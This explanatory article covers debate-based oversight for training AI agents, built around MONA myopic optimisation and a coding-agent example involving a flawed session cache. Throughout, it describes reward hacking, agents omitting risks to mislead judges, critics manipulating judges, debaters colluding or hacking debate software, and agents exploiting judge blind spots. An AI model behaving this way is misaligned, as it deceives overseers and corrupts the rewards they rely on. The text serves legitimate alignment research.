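# Debate over a single proposed agent action

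## Judging an agent one action at a time

Debate over a single proposed action is a method for training AI agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, clicking through web pages or editing files. The agent proposes an action. An advocate (the agent itself or a separate model) argues that the action is good, and a critic argues that it is not. A judge, who may be a human or a weaker model, reads the exchange and reaches a verdict, which the developer turns into a reward for that action alone. The method builds on the debate game proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) and the step-by-step rewards described in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025).

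Suppose a company has a coding agent working on its login service. Whenever a user loads a page, the service checks a database to see whether the user's session is still valid, and these checks slow everything down. The agent writes a change that caches each result in memory for five minutes, so that most page loads no longer touch the database. It then proposes to merge the pull request, which would add the change to the code the company runs. The gain in speed is easy to measure, but the change also creates a risk that is harder to see. If an administrator revokes a user's access one minute after a check, the service will keep admitting that user for another four minutes unless some other part of the code clears the stored result.

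### Rewarding a trajectory and rewarding an action

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions, and training makes those that earned a high reward more likely. At each step, the agent sees a state (for a language-model agent, the conversation so far and its tools' outputs), takes an action, and receives an observation from the environment. The full sequence of actions and observations in one task is called a trajectory. Developers of language-model agents commonly give a single reward at the end of the trajectory, for example 1 if the finished software passes its tests and 0 if it fails.

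That single number carries little information about any particular action. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on this problem, puts the typical length of an agent's task at 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-engineering set-up, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The simplest training methods spread credit and blame evenly across the whole task, so a wrong tool call at the third turn gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct calls after it.

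A developer can instead give each action its own step reward. How much counts as one action is a matter of choice, and could range from a single click to a whole pull request. Step rewards help to locate mistakes. By themselves, however, they do not change what the agent learns to pursue. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent, at step i, to maximise

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where each r is a step reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Later rewards thus flow back to earlier actions, and an action can earn reinforcement for what it makes possible further on. Much of the power of reinforcement learning comes from this.

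Learning from later rewards also causes much of the trouble. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, and an agent that learns from later rewards can do this over several steps. Suppose the coding agent first writes tests for its cache and then proposes the merge, and the reward for the merge depends on how the code does on those tests. Thorough tests earn 0.6 at the first step, but they expose the problem with revoked sessions, so the merge earns only 0.5. Thin tests earn 0.5, but the code passes them all and the merge earns 1. With γ set to 1, the thin tests lead to a total of 1.5 and the thorough ones to 1.1. Training will favour the thin tests, even though the overseer (whoever hands out the rewards) gave them the lower score at the first step.

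Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy that gets a high return only by combining at least two steps. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action gets a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot tells users what they already believe.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that penalising such behaviour when a monitor catches it is enough. Suppose an agent earns reward for completing its mission and loses reward only when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. Training can favour breaking a rule whenever doing so still earns more reward on average, after penalties, than keeping it. More training may then just make the agent better at evading the monitor. In Baum's analysis, improving the monitor helps but leaves the incentive in place.

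### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose a method called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). In myopic optimisation, each action is reinforced only by its own step reward, not by later rewards, which amounts to setting γ to 0 in the formula above. The thin tests now score 0.5 and the thorough ones 0.6, so training favours the thorough ones. Even if the overseer saw no difference between the two sets and gave both 0.5, training would give the agent no reason to prefer the thin set. The main attraction of MONA is that it can remove the incentive for a multi-step hack that nobody has noticed.

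An agent that cared only about immediate results would be of limited use, since a lot of good work (writing tests, for one) pays off later. In MONA the overseer supplies the missing foresight. Approval is a reward for how useful an action looks for the rest of the task, as the overseer sees it when the agent proposes it, and the quantity that the agent learns to maximise becomes

step reward = immediate reward + approval.

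In practice a single score may cover both terms. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's judgment of each step, and training does not reward it for a plan whose steps make no sense to the overseer.

For this to work, approval must not depend on the action's actual consequences. If the overseer merged the pull request, watched the login service for a month and only then scored the proposal, later events would affect the score and the agent would again benefit from arranging them. Farquhar and colleagues describe a spectrum of options. The most cautious overseer asks whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without looking at what the agent does next. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right approach in many cases. At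 the other extreme, the overseer runs the whole trajectory in the real environment and calculates approval from the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

The case for MONA rests on two assumptions. The first is that single actions are easier to evaluate than whole trajectories. One action can go wrong in fewer ways, and the early steps of a longer plan can corrupt the evaluation of later ones or lead to situations unlike any the overseer has met before. The second is that a hack confined to one step is less dangerous than a hack spread over many, because one step can do less.

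Both assumptions depend heavily on the size of the step. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to choose the largest step they can evaluate accurately, and to keep it safely below the size at which one step could do unacceptable harm. The login example is close to both limits. Merging a pull request counts as one action, but the change may run to hundreds of lines and affects every user of the service.

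MONA can also keep an agent from learning good actions that its overseer does not understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo, playing the champion Lee Sedol, made a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who cannot see the point of such a move will not approve it, so an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. In small test environments, MONA avoided multi-step hacks that ordinary reinforcement learning picked up. Even so, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and patch those systems' reward hacking. They also do not claim that MONA rules out multi-step hacks, since a model might pursue one for reasons unrelated to its reward.

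MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive, when choosing an action, to influence all later states and rewards. An agent trained with MONA lacks that incentive but still has one to influence the reward for its present action, including the overseer's approval, so it benefits from making that action look good. The coding agent might describe its pull request in terms of page speed and not mention revoked sessions. If this misleads the overseer, training will reinforce the omission. Asking the agent to explain itself first is compatible with MONA, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it can make single-step hacking more likely. They suggest combining MONA with methods that make the overseer a better judge.

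### The debate game

Such methods are called scalable or amplified oversight, and debate is among the best known. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more hopeful about using debate to improve the overseer's signal than about learning to control how a model generalises from weak supervision, mainly because of debate's theoretical properties. Debate relies on the idea that a person who could not find the flaw in a piece of work may still recognise it once somebody points it out. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), which publicly announced the idea, proposes asking an AI to "point out flaws in any proposed action" and compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses who know far more than the jurors do.

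Irving and colleagues define the game for questions and answers, in five steps:

1. Two agents receive the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a set limit.
4. The judge reads the whole debate and decides which agent has won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so that one agent's win is the other's loss, and each agent trains to maximise its own chance of winning.

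The judge might be told to pick whichever agent said the most useful true thing. In an example from Irving and colleagues, someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Each agent responds to the point that currently decides the question instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, so the judge follows a single path through what may be an enormous tree of possible arguments.

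A debate about the login service could run the same way. The critic says that the cache will let in users whose access an administrator has revoked. The advocate points to a line of code that clears the stored result whenever access is revoked. The critic answers that the service runs on four servers, each with its own memory, and that the line clears only one of them. The judge can now decide whether that line clears all four servers or just one, instead of assessing the whole pull request.

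Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, an agent that says something false gives its opponent a chance to refute it, and the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Otherwise, training for debate could reward persuasive falsehoods. They treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and not in others.

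Irving and colleagues' own evidence came from a toy experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest player and a lying player each declared the digit they would argue for, then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images. It won on only 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance, so much of the benefit came from requiring that commitment.

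The game is only loosely comparable to a real argument, however, because a lying player could pick misleading pixels but not forge them, whereas a model arguing in ordinary language can invent facts. The debate therefore has to include something the judge can check. For the login service, that could be the code itself, provided the judge sees the actual lines rather than a debater's description of them. The judge must also be willing to follow the argument, and OpenAI conceded at the time that people may turn out to be poor judges, because they cannot settle even the simplest disputed fact or because they believe what they want to believe.

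### One debate per action

Irving and colleagues also considered agents that act, such as a system operating a robot. Such an agent cannot work out its second action until it has seen the response to its first, so two debaters have no complete answer to argue over at the start. They wrote that in this setting "we need one debate per action", but left the case to future work.

The remark fits closely with MONA. A debate verdict can serve as approval because the judge bases it on the debaters' arguments about the action, before anyone knows how the action turned out. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives the example of a system that must advise on keeping the climate healthy a century from now. Checking whether the advice was right would take a hundred years, and following bad advice in the meantime would be harmful. With a debate, the user can reward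 the better-argued proposal immediately.

Relying on debaters in this way carries some risk. Farquhar and colleagues discuss an overseer who delegates prediction to something more capable, such as a prediction market. They note that traders might spot a hidden hack, foresee that it will earn a high reward, and bid the action up without saying why. A judge who relies on debaters is also delegating, but the critic wins by exposing what is wrong with the action, so at least one of the better-informed parties has a reason to speak up.

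Debating every action requires many debates during training, 64 for a task of 64 turns. Humans don't have to judge them all, because developers can train a model to predict human verdicts and let it decide most cases. After training, the debates can stop altogether. In the original game, each agent gives its answer at the second step, before the argument begins, and the argument only determines who gets the reward. If training has worked, the agent has learned to give answers that withstand criticism. Irving and colleagues therefore say that in use it is enough to stop after the second step or, for an agent that acts, once it has computed its actions. The coding agent would propose its merge without a debate, having learned what sort of proposal a critic could have successfully challenged.

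This saving assumes that the agent keeps behaving as it did in training. OpenAI said explicitly that debate does not deal with distributional shift, where a system meets situations unlike those it trained on. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) considers an AI research agent that might sabotage the work of the company running it, for instance by producing false results. In that sketch, debate teaches the agent to be honest, and the developer keeps training it throughout deployment so that it stays honest.

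## Who argues for and against the action

In the original debate game both agents have the same role, but in a debate over one proposed action their roles can differ. The developer decides who argues for the action and who argues against it, in what order they speak, what each can see, and how the verdict affects each one's reward. These choices matter because training pushes each participant to do whatever increases its reward, and in some setups the acting agent is rewarded for much more than choosing good actions.

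### Six ways to cast the debate

In the arrangement closest to the original game, two rival agents see the state of the task and each proposes an action. They then take turns attacking the other's proposal and defending their own, with the same zero-sum reward as in that game. At the login service, one agent might propose the cache while its rival proposes an index on the table of sessions, which would make each database check faster without skipping any. The rivals may propose the same action, especially if they are copies of one model, and would then have only details to argue about. A win shows only that one proposal beat the other, and both may be bad.

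A simpler setup has one proposer and one critic. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used it to train a Google DeepMind model on competition mathematics, where a written solution takes the place of the action. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgments supply the reward.) The proposer writes a solution, the critic writes a critique of it, and the judge reads both and votes. The proposer's reward is r, its share of the votes, and the critic's is 1 − r. Each side reasons before writing, and neither its opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning. Because the critic will look for errors and the proposer gets no second turn, the proposer has a reason to answer foreseeable objections in its solution.

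Suppose the coding agent submits its pull request and writes in a short note that page loads no longer wait for the database and that one line of code clears a user's stored result when an administrator revokes access. The critic again replies that the line clears the result on only one of the four servers, the one that handles the revocation. The judge looks at the line and votes eight times. Two votes go to the agent, so the agent earns 0.25 and the critic earns 0.75. Since the agent cannot answer the critic, it can do better next time only by proposing a change that clears the result on all four servers, or by presenting a flawed change so that the critic misses the problem.

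Kenton and colleagues also tried a version with a rebuttal, in which the proposer answers the critique. The judge reads all three turns, and the rebuttal earns the same reward as the proposal. The coding agent might now reply that the load balancer, which distributes traffic among the servers, always sends a given user to the same one. This seems to answer the critique but doesn't, because the administrator's request may reach a different server, and the user's own server will go on admitting them. The critic has no turn left to point this out. If the agent instead knows of a deployment script that relays every such clearing to all four servers, it can quote the script to show that the objection, though reasonable, is wrong and the change is good.

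A developer can also keep the acting agent out of the debate. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Sukovic and Radanovic, 2024) does this for treatment decisions. Two other models see the full state and take turns presenting evidence, one for the acting agent's choice and one for a baseline action. A random draw decides which model starts. The judge sees only the evidence. The winning model receives a reward of 1 and the loser −1, and the acting agent's reward for that step depends on the outcome.

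For the pull request, the baseline action could be the index. One advocate presents the page speeds measured with the cache. The other presents the line of code that clears the cache on only one server, and adds that a revocation takes effect immediately with the index alone. The judge decides which change the evidence supports better, and the coding agent learns from the result without having argued. The choice of baseline matters a lot, because the flawed cache would probably lose to the index but might beat a proposal to leave the service as slow as it is.

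In consultancy, no opponent answers the model's argument. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, distinguishes two versions for questions with two possible answers. In regular consultancy, the developer picks a side at random and the model argues for it. The model's reward is the probability that a less expert judge gives to that side. In open consultancy, the model picks the side itself. Only the open version can teach an agent which action to choose, because the regular version assigns the side at random. In the open version, the coding agent would propose the merge, argue for it, and receive the judge's confidence in it as a reward. The judge would hear about the other three servers only if the agent mentioned them.

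Finally, the critic may be free to agree. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic reads the proposer's answer and declares whether it agrees. The two then write at the same time in each round, without seeing each other's text, and neither may change position. Both can win or both can lose. The study used fixed models to label answers, so no model in the debates earned a training reward. A developer who wanted to train such a critic would have to decide what to reward it for, which is harder than it looks.

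### Should the acting agent defend its own action?

The acting agent may know things about the action that nobody else does. It has been through the whole trajectory, and a critic who sees only the finished change could easily miss the deployment script. The developer can give a separate advocate much of this knowledge by sharing the full trajectory, although reasons that the agent never wrote down would still be missing. Irving and colleagues suggest going further by letting each debater read the other's activations (the numbers a neural network computes internally) from earlier turns. They expect this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, if not to refute.

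Turn order is another reason to let someone answer the critic. In a blog post that shares its title with the paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that the critic has a clear advantage because it can adapt its attack to a proposal it has already read. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in debates between four language models on moral dilemmas and other subjective questions. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain in all but one pairing of models.

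Moving last was also an advantage in the digit game of Irving and colleagues. With six pixels, when the liar did not have to commit to a digit, the honest player won 81.5% of games if the liar moved first but only 67.4% if the honest player did. When the liar had to commit in advance, those rates were 90.4% and 87.4%. So in a longer debate, a critic who has to name its main objection at the start would probably gain less from speaking last.

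The critic's advantage from having the last word matters less if it takes the same share of the votes from every proposal, because the better action still gets more votes and training still favours it. But if the critic wins nearly every debate, good and bad proposals get almost the same share, which gives training little basis for favouring the good ones. In Kenton and colleagues' early trials, critics without a word limit won on almost all problems. A rebuttal gives the advocate the last word instead, as in the load-balancer reply. The measured benefits of a rebuttal are mixed. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, it helped a weakened judge but not the standard one, and Elasky and colleagues found no measurable effect.

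Allowing a rebuttal has the drawback of rewarding the acting agent for persuasion. Kenton and colleagues instructed the agent to try its hardest to argue against the critique, whether or not the critique was right. Because the proposal and the rebuttal share one reward, a flawed action earns more if the agent can argue away the criticism than if the criticism stands. The agent could even leave a harmless oddity in the code for the critic to attack, then easily rebut the objection. MONA keeps an agent from profiting from plans spread over several actions, but a rebuttal puts two moves under one reward, which brings back a small version of the same problem.

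An agent that argues for its own action may end up defending a mistake, and language models show some tendency to do this even when they have nothing to win. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) describes experiments on moral questions in which researchers introduced a position that the model had not initially preferred. Models committed to the position far more often when the prompt presented it as their own earlier judgment, and those that committed then defended it in the next round. The effect of this framing was large in older models and much weaker in newer ones.

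Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied a situation closer to the pull request. They had models rate code patches and other actions, either in a fresh conversation or in the one where the model had produced them. Models tended to rate the same action as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own earlier output. A patch that worked outscored one that failed about 99% of the time in a fresh conversation, but only 92% of the time when the model rated its patch one turn later and 89% when it rated it in the same turn. In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions planted in the code.

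These were ratings, not debates, but an agent that cannot see the flaw in its change will argue for it sincerely. That sincerity may make the problem worse, since Carro and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed. It seems wiser to let the acting agent explain its action once, in the proposal, and to have a separate advocate write any rebuttal after reading the trajectory in a fresh context. A skilled advocate can still get a bad action approved, but the acting agent no longer gets practice at defending bad actions, at least if the two have separate weights.

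### Evening out the turns

Irving and colleagues propose several remedies for the advantage that turn order can give a debater. In one, the debaters make their statements simultaneously, each seeing only the earlier turns. This makes the game symmetric, though perhaps noisier or harder to learn. A debate over a proposed action is never completely symmetric, because the critic needs something to criticise. Elasky and colleagues handle this by starting the simultaneous speeches only after the critic has read the answer.

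The developer can also hold two debates, with each debater going first in one, and ask the judge who did better overall. For the pull request, the advocate would open one debate and the critic would open the other. This doubles the amount the judge has to read. Reordering the speeches of a single debate instead does not work when the debaters take turns, because each speech answers the one before it.

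Irving and colleagues borrow another idea from Go, where the second player gets 6.5 extra points to make up for moving second. A judge could give the weaker position a similar bonus if the scores are graded, as a vote share is. The bonus matters if the developer turns the votes into an accept-or-reject decision. If the acting agent instead earns its vote share, adding the same amount to every action does not change which action earns the most.

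A more radical variant uses a new pair of agents at every turn, and the judge decides who won each pair. Irving and colleagues point out that an agent speaking at turn seven then has no motive to defend a lie or an honest mistake from turn two. The agent that answered the point about the four servers would not be the one that wrote the pull request, and it could win its turn by conceding the point if the judge found that more useful than a denial. However, the judge has to assess single statements in the middle of a debate, which can be difficult in the same way that an amateur can usually tell who won a game of Go but not which moves were mistakes. Games with many players are also harder to solve, and the most impressive results from self-play have come from games with two sides.

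In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates that OpenAI staff and contractors held in 2019, which revealed another asymmetry. Dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true. An honest debater who could only attack that framework seemed to do worse than one with a positive case to present. The resulting rules have both sides build an argument and attack the other's at the same time. An advocate for a baseline action is better placed to do this than a debater who only criticizes, because it can argue for the index as well as against the cache.

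Barnes and colleagues also let a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent that has not seen the later turns. Suppose the coding agent's note had said only that revoking access "clears the cache". The critic can ask a copy of the agent, taken just after it wrote the note, whether this means one server's cache or all four. If the copy says one, the note does not show that revoked users lose access. If it says all four, the code contradicts that answer. If the agent later switches between the two meanings, the critic can show the judge the inconsistency. Debaters therefore find it harder to protect a mistake by changing their story, and the debate does not have to replace the speaker at every turn.

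### Assigned and chosen sides

Many debate experiments assign each debater a side. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained one model to argue for both possible answers to questions about a text, with neither side seeing the other's argument. Each argument earned a reward based on the gap between the judge's scores for the two answers, positive for the winner and negative for the loser. Assigning sides guarantees a disagreement and makes it easy to measure how often the judge finds the truth, but one side always has to argue for a wrong answer.

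Irving and colleagues didn't want any debater to have the job of fooling the judge, so debaters in their game choose what to argue for. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) describes a compromise called open debate, in which one debater picks the answer it prefers and the other has to argue for the opposite one. A debate over a proposed action usually has this form, because the acting agent chooses the action and the critic has to oppose it.

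Roger gives an argument for free choice that does not rely on the model having good intentions. Even a model with hidden aims will learn to pick the correct side if it is rewarded for convincing the judge and the correct side is easier to argue. Free choice can also work better when the judge is erratic. If the true answer is slightly more convincing on average but the judge's reactions vary a lot between arguments, a judge who compares one argument for each side will be right only a little more than half the time. A model that knows the averages will still choose the right side every time. A reply to Roger's post pointed out that debate gains the same benefit if the verdict also trains the model that picks the answer, and Roger agreed. An acting agent that learns from verdicts would therefore gain it too.

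The argument works only if the truth is easier to argue than a falsehood, and a second reply doubted that this is so in consultancy. A capable model can make a plausible case that the square root of 3 is rational, and another that it is irrational. A judge who hears only one of these cases may accept it, but hearing both lets the judge compare them.

A model that is free to choose its side may still not choose honestly. Carro and colleagues described to models a judge whose outlook conflicted with the models' own earlier answers, then asked which side they wanted to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour, but they rarely switched without the description. Similarly, a coding agent that has learned that its judge cares about page speed might propose a faster page even when it rates another change more highly.

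### A critic who always attacks

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that the critic should attack the proposal whether or not it is right. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who makes the best possible case regardless of the client's guilt. Since the developer needs only the proposer's opening turn after training, the critic's honesty matters only for how it affects the proposals. They would regard the debate as working correctly even if the critic lied. They expect an aggressive critic to search hardest for flaws, and its attacks to succeed more often when the flaws are real.

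A critic that decides for itself whether to criticize an action also becomes a kind of second judge, and its mistakes carry over into the debate. If it overlooks the four servers, it will endorse the merge, and the judge will see two capable models agreeing.

A critic's reward may determine how it argues, whatever its instructions. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to act as an "Honest Broker", confirming correct solutions and raising only errors that changed the answer. They told others to present the strongest evidence against the solution and, if they found no error, to direct the judge to the part most worth checking. Both kinds of critic received a reward of 1 − r, so confirming a correct solution reduced their reward. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when both sets of instructions produced the same behaviour.

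However, the judge learns nothing from such a critic's objection until the judge has checked it, and a weak judge may be unable to do so. Brown-Cohen and Kenton admit that their critics fell short of the ideal. Besides pointing out real mistakes, the critics used bold type and capital letters and insisted that there were catastrophic flaws. The researchers had to limit the length of critiques to keep the critics from hacking the judge, and they acknowledge that the limit may also have excluded some substantive criticism.

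An objection means more when the critic could have agreed, but the developer must then decide what to reward the critic for. If the critic earns reward whenever the verdict matches its position, it and the acting agent can both earn reward when the action is accepted, so the easiest course for both is to agree. If the critic earns reward for leading the judge to the correct verdict, the developer must already know that verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried the second approach on problems with known answers, and the critic improved only slowly.

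### One model or two

The same model can argue both for and against the action. Irving and colleagues favour this because a debater that is much stronger than its opponent may tell lies that the opponent cannot refute, and shared weights keep the two evenly matched. Kenton and colleagues trained a single model in both roles, with roughly half of each batch for each role. They note that learning one role may interfere with learning the other, but that separate weights would double the memory required. Sukovic and Radanovic tried both shared and separate weights. With separate weights, they gave one debater 25 times as many training steps per round as the other, so that the other had to learn to defend itself against a very strong opponent.

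A copy of the acting agent may share its blind spots. If the agent missed the other three servers, its copy may miss them too. The results of Khullar and colleagues are somewhat reassuring, because models judged their own patches well in a fresh conversation, and merely telling a model that it had written a patch did not produce the bias. A critic can probably share weights with the acting agent, as long as it is given the action as new material and not as a continuation of its own work.

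### Collusion

Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. The judge depends on this because a claim the critic doesn't challenge looks sound. Barnes and colleagues tell their judges to accept as true anything that both sides agree on. A colluding critic could spend its whole turn on the cache's variable names and never mention revoked sessions. The pull request would then appear to have survived criticism, and the judge might trust it more than if there had been no debate.

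The main protection against collusion is that debate is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when both act honestly, but this seemed to make things worse. Nobody can define honesty in advance, so the agents could collect the joint reward by telling mutually consistent lies. In a zero-sum game, a critic that keeps quiet about a flaw gives up reward, so training will reinforce a critic that points it out.

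However, training can reinforce only what a model tries. Roger observes that debaters on opposite sides do not necessarily want to beat each other, and a critic that never attempts a serious objection will never be rewarded for one. The problem may be worse if the debaters share weights, because the rewards of the two roles always sum to 1 and a model that cared about its total across both roles would lose nothing by colluding. Irving and colleagues also mention that a very capable agent might hack the debate software so that both sides always win, and the game would no longer be zero-sum.

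For these reasons Brown-Cohen and Kenton see debate mainly as a way to train models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude, using a reward that discourages them from starting. They are more cautious about using it to oversee models that may already be misaligned. A developer who suspects the coding agent of hidden aims has little reason to trust a copy of it as the critic.

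## Turning the judge's verdict into a reward for the step

A judge's verdict may be a yes or no, a set of votes, a preference between two actions, or a score. Reinforcement learning needs one number for each action. How a developer converts the verdict into that number affects which actions the agent learns to propose and how the debaters learn to argue.

### From a verdict to a number

The simplest rule gives the acting agent 1 if the judge accepts the action and 0 if the judge rejects it. A language model judge may answer differently each time, so the developer can ask it n times and reward the agent with r, the fraction of votes to accept. The critic then gets 1 − r. Kenton and colleagues set n to 8. The two rewards add up to 1, but subtracting ½ from each would make the game zero-sum without changing the best strategies.

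If the judge accepts an action with probability p, collecting more votes reduces the noise in the reward r but leaves its average at p. For n independent votes, the standard deviation of r is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 0.43 for one vote and 0.15 for eight when p = 0.75. More votes don't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. For example, if the judge mistakenly treats the login service's four servers as sharing one memory, all eight votes will probably be wrong.

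In a debate against a baseline action, the judge compares two actions. Let J(a, e) be the judge's score for action a given the evidence e that the debaters have presented, and let b be the baseline action. Sukovic and Radanovic define the outcome for the side arguing for a as

+1 if J(a, e) > J(b, e)

0 if J(a, e) = J(b, e)

−1 if J(a, e) < J(b, e)

and multiply it by a constant to get the debate reward (they also mix in the environment's own reward and add up later steps, so their agent is not myopic). If the baseline is the database index and the coding agent proposes that same index, the result is a draw and the agent earns 0. If it proposes the cache and the judge scores the cache at 0.51 and the index at 0.49, the agent earns the same +1 as it would for 0.9 against 0.1. Training therefore pushes the agent to beat the baseline reliably, without caring by how much. Once it nearly always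 wins, almost every action earns +1, and the developer needs a stronger baseline to teach it anything more.

A judge can be easier to exploit when it compares two actions than when it judges each separately, even though seeing a good action next to a bad one should make the difference obvious. Kenton and colleagues trained a model without a critic by showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences rested partly on things other than correctness. In preliminary trials, debates that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic.

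Irving and colleagues suggest a graded score, in which the judge gives one debater any number between −1 and 1 and the other debater gets the negative of that number. They suggest this because all-or-nothing payoffs reward risky play. In Go, for example, only winning counts, so a player who is behind will often start a large fight that worsens the expected final score but raises the chance of winning.

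The same thing can happen in a rebuttal. Suppose the advocate for the cache is losing. It can concede the point about the four servers and defend what is left of its case, which leads to a score of −0.2. Or it can bluff about the load balancer, which leads to +0.4 if the judge believes it (a 30% chance) and −0.9 if not. The average scores are

concede: −0.2

bluff: 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × (−0.9) = −0.51

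so a graded score favours conceding. If only winning and losing count, conceding always earns −1, while bluffing earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and training favours the bluff.

Irving and colleagues don't think risky play is always bad, since a losing debater may also look for a subtle argument that has a small chance of being decisive. A graded score is also harder for the judge to give. A vote share is something of a compromise, since it behaves like a graded score when the judge's votes are split but is close to all-or-nothing if all eight votes nearly always agree.

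### Keeping a verdict with its own action

The number then goes into the training objective, which at step i is either the ordinary discounted sum rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … or, in myopic optimisation, rᵢ alone. Holding a debate at every step does not by itself make training myopic. Suppose the coding agent has a three-step task, and a judge decides a debate on each step. The agent writes a page of documentation about the login service, then writes the caching code, then proposes the merge. The documentation may or may not state that the service runs on four servers, and the judge of the last debate will rely on the documentation. With γ = 0.9, the vote shares might be as follows.

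| Documentation | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Ordinary objective at step 1 | Myopic objective at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the four servers | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.48 | 0.7 |
| Leaves them out | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.87 | 0.6 |

The judge correctly preferred the fuller documentation at the first step. The ordinary objective still favours leaving out the servers, because doing so loses only 0.1 at the first step and gains 0.6 at the third, worth 0.49 after discounting. Under this objective, the verdict on the merge also counts towards the reward for the documentation. Under the myopic objective, it counts only towards the merge, so training favours the fuller documentation.

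Myopic optimisation does not fix the third step. If the documentation is incomplete for some other reason, the merge still receives 0.9 and training still reinforces it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that an agent that finds such an opportunity by chance is much less dangerous than one trained to create it.

The ordinary objective also rewards an agent for taking more steps if every step earns a positive vote share. With γ = 1, one pull request that wins 80% of the votes earns 0.8, but splitting the same change into five pull requests that each win 80% earns 4. The myopic objective compares only the actions available at one moment, so it doesn't reward extra steps.

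As a middle option, a developer could let rewards flow back over a fixed number of steps. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where an agent had to push a block into a hole, and could cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. The agent was more likely to cheat when the horizon was longer. But when they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Debate verdicts will be noisy too, so a strictly myopic agent depends heavily on their quality.

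### When the judge makes mistakes

A critic can make the reward more informative even if the judge remains quite unreliable. Suppose that without a critic, the judge accepts 90% of good actions and 60% of bad ones. If acceptance earns 1 and rejection earns 0, a good action earns 0.9 on average and a bad one 0.6, a gap of 0.3. If adding a critic makes the judge more suspicious, so that it accepts 85% of good actions and 25% of bad ones, the gap widens to 0.6.

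Training depends on this gap, because it reinforces an action to the extent that the action earns more than the alternatives. Suppose a fraction q of the agent's proposals are good. Its average reward is

without a critic: 0.6 + 0.3q

with a critic: 0.25 + 0.6q

so the same improvement in its proposals is worth twice as much when there is a critic. The gap is also the largest advantage that a bad action can get from elsewhere before training favours it. Say the developer adds an immediate reward of 0.4 for faster page loads, which the flawed cache earns and a safer change does not. Without a critic, the cache earns 1.0 in total and the safer change 0.9. With a critic, the cache earns 0.65 and the safer change 0.85.

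The critic makes the judge reject 15% of good actions instead of 10%. This does little harm in training as long as the gap between the rejection rates for good and bad actions widens. It would do more harm if the verdict also decided whether the action went ahead.

These averages do not protect against an agent that searches for the bad actions the judge accepts. The figure of 25% describes the bad actions that the agent was proposing when somebody measured it, and it may conceal large differences. Perhaps nine-tenths of them have a flaw that is visible in the changed code, and the judge accepts only 17% of those. The other tenth have a flaw that shows up only in the configuration of some other system, and the judge accepts 97%. Together this gives

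0.9 × 0.17 + 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.25

but the second group earns more than the average good action. Training reinforces whatever earns most, so the agent will come to propose more actions of that kind. If eventually all its bad actions are of that kind, the judge accepts 97% of them, and the gap has gone from +0.6 to −0.12, although neither the judge nor the critic has changed.

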